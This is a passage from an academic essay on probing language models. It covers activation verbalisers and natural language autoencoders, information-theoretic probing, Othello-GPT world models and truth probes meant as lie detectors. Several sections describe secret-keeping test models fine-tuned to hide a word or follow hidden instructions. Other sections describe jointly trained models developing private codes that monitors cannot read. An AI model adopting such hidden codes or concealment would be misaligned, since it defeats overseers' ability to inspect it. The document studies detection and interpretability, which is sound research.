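Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. The second comparison suits Cao better, since on her view a contribution from the probe doesn't count against a candidate representation. For her, control tasks and code lengths are best understood as ways to decide which candidates are worth manipulating.

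But a skilled probe makes that next step harder. With a linear probe, the researcher can push an activation vector along a single direction. The multilayer probe that seemed to combine plurality with being a name has no such single direction, and an edit that changes its output might change only one of the two properties. If the verb then switched from "are" to "is", plurality alone could explain the switch. The researcher would have to edit each property separately and then both together. If the network responded to plural names in a way that neither property explained, Cao could count the group as a representation, no matter how unselective the probe that found it was.

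## When the probe is itself a language model

Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe could memorise a random tag for each of thousands of words, but it held no information before they trained it. A verbaliser is a complete language model that answers questions in words about another model's activations. It already contains information about which dishes are Spanish and which names are common in Pakistan. If it reports that a network represents a man as Pakistani, the network may have encoded his nationality, or the verbaliser may have inferred it from his name.

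### How a verbaliser works

The researcher runs a text through the model being studied and stores the activation vectors. She then writes a prompt for the verbaliser that contains one placeholder token for each vector, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the verbaliser processes this prompt, she inserts the stored vectors at the placeholders, and the verbaliser then answers the question.

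Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the vectors with this formula:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the verbaliser's own vector at placeholder i, vᵢ is the vector from the studied model, and ‖ ‖ means length. Suppose hᵢ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and vᵢ is (0, 10). The formula shrinks vᵢ to (0, 5) and adds it to hᵢ, giving (3, 9). This lets the verbaliser take in vectors of very different lengths, but their original lengths are lost.

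As with other probes, training changes only the verbaliser's weights. The verbaliser usually starts as a copy of the studied model, so the two share most of their knowledge. An older method, Patchscopes, inserts a vector into an unmodified model.

### LatentQA and activation oracles

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a verbaliser on 16,732 examples. In each, the studied model received an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and then had a conversation. The verbaliser had to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the studied model's activations. As Barez and colleagues explain, another language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers. Some examples included activations only from the conversation, so the verbaliser had to detect the instruction from its effect on later tokens.

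Karvonen and colleagues wanted a verbaliser, which they call an activation oracle, that could answer almost any question. They trained it on about a million examples, combining Pan and colleagues' data with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and a task that needs no labels. In that task, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after it. Predicting the earlier tokens in effect trains the oracle to recover the studied model's input.

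They then tested the oracles on twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to play the game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and the word doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that uses the model's internals.

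In another test, copies of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, against 52% for the best such method. This is weaker evidence that the oracle read something the text doesn't show, because the prompts contained the instructions in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. Looking inside the studied model also wasn't always necessary, since a method that only prompted it did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

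### Can the verbaliser manage without the activations?

A verbaliser's correct answer might come from the studied model's computations or knowledge. But the verbaliser might also use the activations only to recover the input text, or answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, designed controls to distinguish these possibilities. They use "privileged information" to mean information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

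Li and colleagues began with a test that Pan and colleagues had also used. The studied model reads a text that mentions, say, the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. The test has six kinds of question like this. Li and colleagues compared a verbaliser trained on Pan and colleagues' data with the same base model given only the text and the question.

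They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. The reconstruction was almost perfect when the model had the activations for every token. When it had only one activation, it kept the gist but not the details, changing a release date of "May 2, 2003" to "September 23, 2003". An ordinary language model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text.

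| What the answering model received | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Activations for all tokens | 64% |
| The original text | 64% |
| Text reconstructed from the activations for all tokens | 64% |
| One activation, with Patchscopes | 38% |

These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B. With Ministral 8B, the original text did better than the activations, by 68% to 61%. This shows that a high score on this test is no evidence of privileged information, though it doesn't show that the verbaliser ignored the activations.

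*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses the reconstruction control as a method. One model recovers text from the activations, and a second answers questions from that text alone. This reportedly outperforms verbalisers that answer directly. It may be a good way to get accurate answers, but the second model can report only what the recovered text contains.

### Facts that only the studied model learned

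For a harder test, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and fine-tuned models on 500 biographies and interviews about each of them. They then gave the studied model a prompt like "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the verbaliser about his country, favourite food and four other attributes. The prompt contains only a name, so it doesn't state any of the answers.

They made three versions of the dataset. In the first, the facts suit the names, so Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, they shuffled the facts, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and facts are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria. The table shows how often the verbaliser and a text-only model named the right country.

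| What the studied model learned | Verbaliser | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible facts | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled facts | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy names and facts | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues also scored the verbaliser's answers about the shuffled model against the plausible facts, which that model had never been taught, and found 94% accuracy. The verbaliser apparently got the name from the activations and guessed the country from the name, so the first row alone would be misleading evidence of its success.

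Patchscopes did better on shuffled sports and board games, scoring 24% and 27%. However, it inserts each vector into every layer in turn and is marked correct if any of these attempts contains the right answer. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only model the same number of guesses, it scored 19% on both.

### Tracing one answer

Suppose the studied model has learned the shuffled facts, and the verbaliser outputs France as Mohammad Aziz's country of origin. The name suggests Pakistan and France does not appear in the prompt, so the answer probably came from the studied model.

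The answer "Pakistan" would be harder to trace, because the studied model was an ordinary Llama before anyone taught it about Aziz, and it may still associate his name with Pakistan. The verbaliser could then be reporting an old association that really is in the activations. Li and colleagues' 94% doesn't rule this out, since the two models began with much the same associations. The fantasy names avoid the problem because neither model had any associations with them.

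Suppose the prompt also mentioned France and the verbaliser answered "France". To distinguish all three sources, the researcher could make each of these changes on its own and ask the verbaliser again.

| Change | If the studied model's knowledge was the source | If the text was | If the verbaliser's knowledge was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use activations from a copy that never learned about Aziz | Answer changes | Stays | Stays |
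| Answer from the reconstructed text, without the activations | Answer changes | Stays | Stays |
| Delete "France" from the prompt | Stays | Answer changes | Stays |
| Teach the verbaliser that Aziz is from Brazil | Stays | Stays | Answer changes |

The model that receives the reconstructed text has to have the same knowledge as the verbaliser. Otherwise, the second change would also remove a fact that the verbaliser supplied. A real answer may draw on more than one source, and then several of the changes could affect it.

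Li and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one in the last row. They trained a verbaliser on facts about a larger fantasy world, then gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbaliser should have failed, but this one averaged 27% across the six attributes. It did no better, averaging 24%, when the studied model had also been trained on the fantasy facts. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten options.

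Li and colleagues conclude that a verbaliser's answers often come from its own knowledge, and that accurate answers may require the verbaliser and the model it describes to contain the same knowledge. They still consider verbalisation promising, but want evaluations that control for which model the knowledge comes from.

### The reply from activation oracles

A verbaliser can't recover information that isn't in the activations. Li and colleagues confirmed that the fantasy model had learned its facts, since it could complete a sentence about a person's country with 86% accuracy. But a model might retrieve the country only when a prompt calls for it, and "My name is" doesn't. A logistic probe trained on activations from the larger fantasy world scored between 18% and 38%, which suggests that the activations contained little information about the facts. These figures are rough because the test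 set had only 40 people.

Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point in reply. They built their own shuffled dataset of 100 people because the original wasn't public. Their oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% for the same models without training, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. They note that the fine-tuned models' knowledge was brittle, since the models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when asked the same things as yes-or-no questions.

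The improvement from 5% to 14% is modest, and training might have made the oracles better at guessing rather than at reading activations. One could check by testing the trained oracles on activations for the same names from a model that never learned the facts.

The Taboo result is a better answer to Li and colleagues, although Karvonen and colleagues don't present it in this way. The prompts contain nothing about the secret word, so an oracle that only recovered the text would have no reason to answer differently for different copies of Gemma. Suppose it says word w with probability q(w), whichever copy it is given. If the twenty secret words are w₁ to w₂₀, its average accuracy is

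(q(w₁) + … + q(w₂₀)) / 20

If the words are all different and each answer names only one word, the probabilities add up to at most 1, so accuracy can't exceed 5%. The oracle's 21% must therefore depend on some difference between the copies' activations.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) isolate that difference by subtracting the original model's activations from those of its Taboo version. This should remove much of what the text contributes to both. Verbalising the result recovers the secret word for most of the models.

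So verbalisers can sometimes convey privileged information, but it's hard to know when. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found that the oracles' stated confidence gave no useful signal. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was a better signal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept may be present in the activations even when an oracle can't put it into words, so a failure to name something is also ambiguous.

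### Checking a description by reconstruction

The main successor is the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models trained together without questions that have known answers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A verbaliser turns an activation vector into a description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Both are trained to bring the reconstructed vector closer to the original. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

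However, a description can support a good reconstruction without being true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the input, and that training doesn't make them less frequent. The starting point of training also matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that both models first train on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude, because joint training from plain copies of the studied model was unstable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that started from deliberately bad guesses instead, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. The resulting pair reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

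The two models might achieve this with a private code, in which "dogs" means something to the reconstructor that it wouldn't mean to a human reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of models trained together consistently developed such codes in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for one in a released autoencoder and didn't find it. When an unrelated model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the reconstructions barely changed.

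But Denamganaï did find a different problem. He used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The verbaliser's description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat versions of itself that contained one added false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test was also easier than a human reader's task, because the reconstructor's output could be compared with the true activation, which a human reader never sees.

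### What has the verbaliser identified?

The descriptions in Denamganaï's test can be matched to their activations almost perfectly, but they don't reliably describe what those activations contain. It is similarly unclear what the Taboo oracle detects. When it answers "tree", the state it has detected might mean that the secret word is "tree", that the next hint should be about trees, or just that trees are relevant. The researcher asked for the secret word, so the part of the answer that identifies "tree" as that word came from her question.

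On Cao's view, a verbaliser is a legitimate probe, but the candidate it picks out depends on both the verbaliser and the wording of the question. Li and colleagues asked about the same activations for the New Zealand coin in several ways. A question about the "monetary unit" produced the answer "New Zealand dollar", while one about the "legal tender" produced the fifty-cent coin. When the question stated that the currency must be the shekel, the verbaliser's answer matched. Cao could treat these as different candidates and ask which behaves as expected under manipulation.

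For a realist, whether the model that learned the shuffled facts represents Aziz as Pakistani depends on whether it uses such a state when it generates text about him. The verbaliser's output alone doesn't settle this. Egan could regard that output as a gloss produced by a machine, and the autoencoder's training on Claude's summaries fits this description fairly well. A sceptic could accept that the Taboo copies differ internally but deny that describing the difference in words shows it has content.

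Manipulating activations is harder with a verbaliser than with a linear probe, because a sentence doesn't specify which direction to push them in. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their question-and-answer format doesn't let researchers test hypotheses by targeted intervention. With an autoencoder, a researcher might get around this by changing "tree" to "river" in a description, having the reconstructor turn the edited description into a vector, and inserting that vector into the studied model. But if the reconstructor barely distinguishes true claims from false ones, the new vector may not differ from the old one in the way she intended.

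## Does what is represented depend on the class of decoder?

A researcher who probes the same activation vectors with a weighted sum, a network with hidden layers and a whole language model can get different answers about what the vectors contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for trusting the most powerful probe available, but the same argument implies that probing reveals hardly anything about the network being probed.

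### Why a layer can't add information

The argument treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the measure that Yetman also uses. For a property T, such as a word's part of speech, and the activation vectors h(S) that a network computes for a sentence S, this is

I(T; h(S)) = H(T) − H(T | h(S))

A probe's cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | h(S)), so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and h(S). Better probes give tighter bounds. From this point of view, it doesn't matter whether a probe found the property or learned to compute it.

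The data processing inequality implies that computing h(S) from S can't add information about T:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; h(S))

The paper then assumes that every activation vector is unique, so that different sentences never share one. In that case some function h⁻¹ recovers the sentence from its vectors, and applying the inequality to h⁻¹ gives

I(T; h(S)) ≥ I(T; h⁻¹(h(S))) = I(T; S)

Together, the two lines imply that I(T; h(S)) = I(T; S), which means the activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This holds for any layer of any network that satisfies the assumption, trained or not, so we can't use mutual information to show that a layer has learned a property.

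The paper's measurements show how far real probes are from this ideal. It compares BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. If BERT's vectors determine the word, they must carry at least as much information as fastText's. For English parts of speech, BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.39. But for Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.23, which would be impossible if the probes measured the true mutual information. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of eleven languages.

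The paper attributes this result to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, even though each estimate came from the best of 50 trained probes. Its estimates therefore reflect how easily probes of a certain kind can extract the property. The paper recommends that future work define this "ease of extraction" rigorously.

### Do different sentences always get different vectors?

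The assumption that each sentence has a unique vector sounds plausible, since there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a version of it for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. If the model uses smooth activation functions, the squared distance between the final vectors of any two different prompts is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some weights do separate the two prompts, so random initial weights separate them with probability one. A finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent can't undo this.

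Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that shared a vector. Their algorithm recovers a prompt exactly from the vectors at all its positions, by trying tokens at each position until one produces the matching vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to a model's output probabilities. If the extension holds, even the probabilities for the next word contain all the information in the prompt.

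The theorem concerns the vector at the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, earlier vectors can't depend on later words, so "love" gets the same vector at the start of "love is blind", where it is a noun, and "love your neighbour", where it is a verb. That vector carries less information about the word's part of speech than the whole sentence does. This difference results from the order of processing, so it would also occur in an untrained model.

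The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible 3,900-token texts than vectors, and some of those texts must share a vector. But nearly all of those texts would be gibberish, and the assumption seems safe for ordinary sentences.

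The mathematics mostly holds up, but mutual information is a problematic measure of what a network has learned because it doesn't account for the computation needed to recover the input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that doing this computation efficiently is the hard part.

### Counting only usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with the example of intercepted messages in code. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. To capture this, Xu and colleagues specify a "predictive family" V, the set of functions that an observer is allowed to use. Each function f takes an input x, or no input (∅), and returns probabilities for the label y. Then

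H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can approach

H_V(Y | ∅) = the same when f receives no input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information. The family V must let the observer ignore the input, so that having the input never makes the observer's predictions worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

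When the decoder family V is restricted, the data processing inequality no longer holds for usable information. If V contains functions that can extract information from English text but can't break codes, decrypting a message raises its usable information from about zero. A network can similarly raise usable information by turning pixels into features that a linear classifier can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information about a property but low usable information if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form.

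*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", which is close to Cao's language. This gives one precise sense to the claim that what we find is relative to a probe, though here it is relative to a class of probes, V. Once someone has chosen V, the amount of usable information depends only on the activations and the labels.

### A label that linear probes can't read

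Suppose an activation vector has two entries, a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so y is the "exclusive or" of a and b. A linear probe for two labels (logistic regression) computes z = w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts 1 when z is positive.

| a | b | y | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
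| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |

Without the vector, the two labels are equally likely, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The vector removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

For the linear probe, let the margin m be z when y is 1 and −z when y is 0. The loss on each row is log₂(1 + e^(−m)). Adding up the four margins gives

−c + (w₂ + c) + (w₁ + c) − (w₁ + w₂ + c) = 0

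The loss is a convex function of m, so its average is at least the loss at the average margin, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The probe can therefore do no better than guessing, and the usable information is 0 bits.

Accuracy can hide this. The score a + b − ½ gives the right label on three of the four rows (75% accuracy), but it gives the wrong label on the fourth such a high probability that its average loss is 1.13 bits.

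A probe with a hidden layer of two units, u₁ = max(0, a + b) and u₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), can compute u₁ − 2u₂, which is 1 when the entries differ and 0 when they match. If its score is K(u₁ − 2u₂ − ½), every margin is K/2. The probe then extracts 0.55 bits when K is 2 and 0.99 bits when K is 10, approaching 1 bit as K grows.

The network could do this computation instead. If its next layer added a third entry equal to ab, then a + b − 2ab would equal y, and a linear probe could also approach 1 bit. The layer would therefore increase the usable information for linear probes, while the mutual information would stay at 1 bit.

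### What a layer makes usable beyond the word itself

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Conditional probing* that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. They point out that a function assigning each sentence a unique integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation, yet BERT's representation is more useful.

They also improve on a standard baseline. Researchers often subtract a probe's score on plain word vectors from its score on a later layer. Suppose a layer encoded only those parts of speech that the word leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the layer would score worse than the word vectors, and the subtraction would give it less than nothing for information that only it provides. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe both vectors and calculate

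Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is the word vector, h is the later layer's activation vector, 0 is a vector of zeros, and Perf is the probe's performance. If performance is negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the usable information that h adds to B.

With ELMo, the ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech at the first layer and 0.16 at the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline came from losing information that the word vector already supplied, which partly supports what Hewitt and Liang suspected in 2019. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, information missing from the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than the ordinary subtraction suggested.

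All these probes were linear, and another family of probes might give different trends. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network lays out the information. A linear probe's failure counts against a linear layout but doesn't rule out other layouts.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs?

Research on Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts legal moves in Othello, shows that combining the wrong family of probes with the wrong labels can mislead researchers. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and probes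 with one hidden layer did well, so they concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to linear probes but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the model's layers. The first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the last from Nanda and colleagues.

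| Probe | Labels | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 0.4% | 9.1% |

The pattern probably arises because a disc's colour is an exclusive or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is theirs and white is about to move. If the model encodes ownership and turn along separate directions, a linear probe can't combine them to get the colour, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The linear probe could still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the board on average. If it spotted all of these and guessed the other colours at random, it would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is close to what Li and colleagues found.

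*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, rather than the model, computed the board. Li and colleagues controlled for this by testing the same kind of probe on an untrained Othello-GPT. It was wrong on at least 25.4% of squares, so it couldn't work out the whole game by itself. But if the exclusive-or explanation is correct, the probe did compute the last step, from ownership to colour.

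Both groups also edited the board. Li and colleagues chose a square and changed the activations in small steps until their probe reported a new colour there:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, p(x) is the probe's prediction, B′ is the edited board, L is the cross-entropy between p(x) and B′, and α is the step size. They made this change at the latest move, from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed.

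The average was 0.12 errors over 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction to the activation vectors. This gave 0.10 errors for flipping a disc and 0.02 for erasing one, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 for the more complicated method.

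Later studies have confirmed the linear result. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for ownership succeeded even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and also finds support for an internal board.

### One representation or two?

"Black" and "mine" are different contents, since black discs belong to the opponent whenever white is about to move. But on any given turn, changing a disc's colour and changing its owner are the same change to the board, so the success of Li and colleagues' edits doesn't show that the model uses colours. Their method may have worked by pushing the activations along the ownership directions. One could check this by comparing the edits with the directions that Nanda and colleagues found.

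A better test would edit the state that records whose turn it is and leave the ownership directions alone. The legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the current player, which belong to the opponent and which squares are empty, so a model that uses ownership doesn't need to represent colours. Its predicted moves should stay the same after the edit. If the model instead stores colours and combines them with the turn, it should predict the other player's moves.

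The evidence so far favours the view that the model represents ownership rather than colour. A linear probe can use the same direction to decode a square's ownership on both players' turns, but no linear probe found such a direction for colour. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to play, or only to the opponent's. A realist can therefore say that the model has one representation of the board, which the first study described indirectly.

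On Cao's view, each probe yields a different candidate for what is represented, and both candidates have passed the manipulation tests so far. The choice of decoder determines which candidates researchers consider, but a test like editing the turn could still show that one fits the role better.

There may also be more than one way to divide up the vehicles. Nanda and colleagues' probe has 192 directions, one for each state of each square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure that these directions share, treating squares and colours as distinct concepts. If the direction for "C4 is mine" combines a vector for C4 with a vector for "mine", then either the directions or the vectors that the model combines to make them could count as the vehicles.

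### Is any class of decoder special?

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, try to avoid choosing a class of decoder. They start with each labelled activation vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the closest two clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster's convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing its points) would overlap the hull of a cluster with a different label. If they end with one cluster per label, straight boundaries can separate the labels.

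In the exclusive-or example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) can merge into a line segment, but then (0, 1) and (1, 0) can't merge, because their segment would cross the first. This leaves three clusters for two labels, so a linear probe must fail.

On a part-of-speech task with 17 labels, Zhou and Srikumar found 17 clusters for four of the five models they tested and 1,487 for the fifth, RoBERTa-large. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so a small number of exceptions can produce a large number of clusters. The method avoids training a probe, but it still gives linear boundaries a special role because it tests whether two clusters overlap by searching for a linear boundary between them.

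Perhaps the network itself determines which decoders count. Baker and colleagues point out that a person's brain contains a specialised decoder that can extract an object's identity from the retina's output. So one could say that the retina, like their encrypted file, represents its contents for its owner but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power.

The corresponding decoder in a language model is the rest of the network. Each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, which seems to favour linear probes. But a transformer layer usually contains a hidden layer, so a single transformer layer could also compute exclusive or. The layers that follow an early layer can together compute far more, while only a weighted sum follows the last layer. The class of fair decoders would then shrink with depth. The input would represent everything the network later computes from it,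 which many people would find as odd as saying that the retina represents objects.

One can avoid this dependence on the class of decoder by asking what the network's later layers extract with their present weights. That leaves only one decoder, however, and changes the question from what the network could use to what it does use.

The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, gives a different reason to favour linear probes. If it is true, linear probes match how networks store information and aren't just convenient. Nanda and colleagues suggest that such directions may emerge because matrix multiplication lets each unit easily extract its own subset of linear features. In 2023 they called the hypothesis controversial and offered Othello-GPT as evidence for it, because this apparent counterexample had turned out to be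 linear.

However, it was linear only when they changed the labels. If researchers can always do that, they can explain away any failure of a linear probe by saying they haven't found the right property yet. Nanda and colleagues are aware of this problem and illustrate it with an imagined network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They conclude that "what constitutes a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder".

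That seems too pessimistic about their own result. Ownership is easy to define without looking at the activations, and adding its direction to them changes the moves as predicted. An arbitrary property constructed to make a probe linear would be unlikely to pass both tests.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put the restriction on decoders into a definition. Let α turn the state of the world into the network's input, and let f₁ turn that input into activations. The activations contain a world model M if there are functions φ and g such that

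φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

In Othello-GPT, φ maps a game to its current board, and g is a probe that reads the board from the activations. Both must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher specifies in advance. Without this limit, g could itself compute the board, and its success would show only that the input contained enough information and that the network had preserved it.

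They add three conditions:

- **Learned:** no equally simple function can read M directly from the input.
- **Emergent:** no simple function can read M from the output, so that the task itself doesn't supply it.
- **Causal:** M predicts some aspect of the output, including when researchers change the activations.

The first condition answers the worry about mutual information, because it compares what the same class of decoders can extract from the input and from the activations. In Othello, whether a square is empty is a linear function of the moves, so it doesn't count as learned under this condition. Flips are harder to compute from the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. A linear probe for ownership closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and the best possible score, and a nonlinear probe did no better.

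The definition still doesn't determine which class is right. Othello-GPT has a world model of ownership but not of colour if g must be linear, and of both if g may have a hidden layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a world model may explain only part of what a network does, and say that Othello-GPT also relies on brittle heuristics.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier research as showing that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. It may have a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still worked, averaging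 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit.

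## Does the probe pick out the same thing in new settings?

Cao requires researchers to identify a state and then identify it again later. So far, the later cases have mostly been new sentences or games of the kind the probe was trained on. A probe can pass that test and still fail when the sentences change in some ordinary way, such as by including the word "not". Truth is the best-studied case, because researchers hope to use truth probes as lie detectors for language models.

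### Truth and its neighbours

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell true statements about cities from false ones, using only statements without "not". Each statement also either pairs a city with its own country or doesn't.

| Statement | In the training set? | True? | Pairs the city with its own country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | Yes | No | No |
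| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes | No |

The two properties coincide on the training statements, so testing the probe on more statements of that kind can't show which one it detects. They are opposites on the negated statements, so a probe for truth would get all of these right and a probe for pairing would get all of them wrong.

A probe could plausibly be detecting pairing instead of truth, because pairing helps a language model predict the next word. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigned "France" a higher probability than any other country.

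A probe can miss truth even if the network encodes it perfectly. An activation vector might have one entry for truth, which is 1 or −1, and one for whether the statement pairs a city with its own country, which is 3 or −3. "Paris is in France" gives (1, 3) and "Paris is in Japan" gives (−1, −3). If a linear probe starts with zero weights, training on these statements moves the weights in the direction (1, 3), so the larger entry gets the larger weight. With weights of (1, 3), "Paris is not in France", which gives (−1, 3), scores −1 + 9 = 8, and the probe calls it true. "Paris is not in Japan" gives (1, −3) and scores −8, so the probe calls it false. Both answers are wrong, though the first entry alone would have given the right ones. If the researcher adds the negated statements to the training set, the best weight for pairing becomes zero and the probe can classify all four statements correctly.

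### Levinstein and Herrmann's negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this kind of test on an existing method. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes with three hidden layers on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, chemical elements and companies. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training set, to check that it had learned something more general than facts about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, using activation vectors from three late layers. Accuracy on the omitted subject ranged from 69% to 97%.

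They then negated some of the statements, producing sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The ranges below cover the three layers.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
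| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

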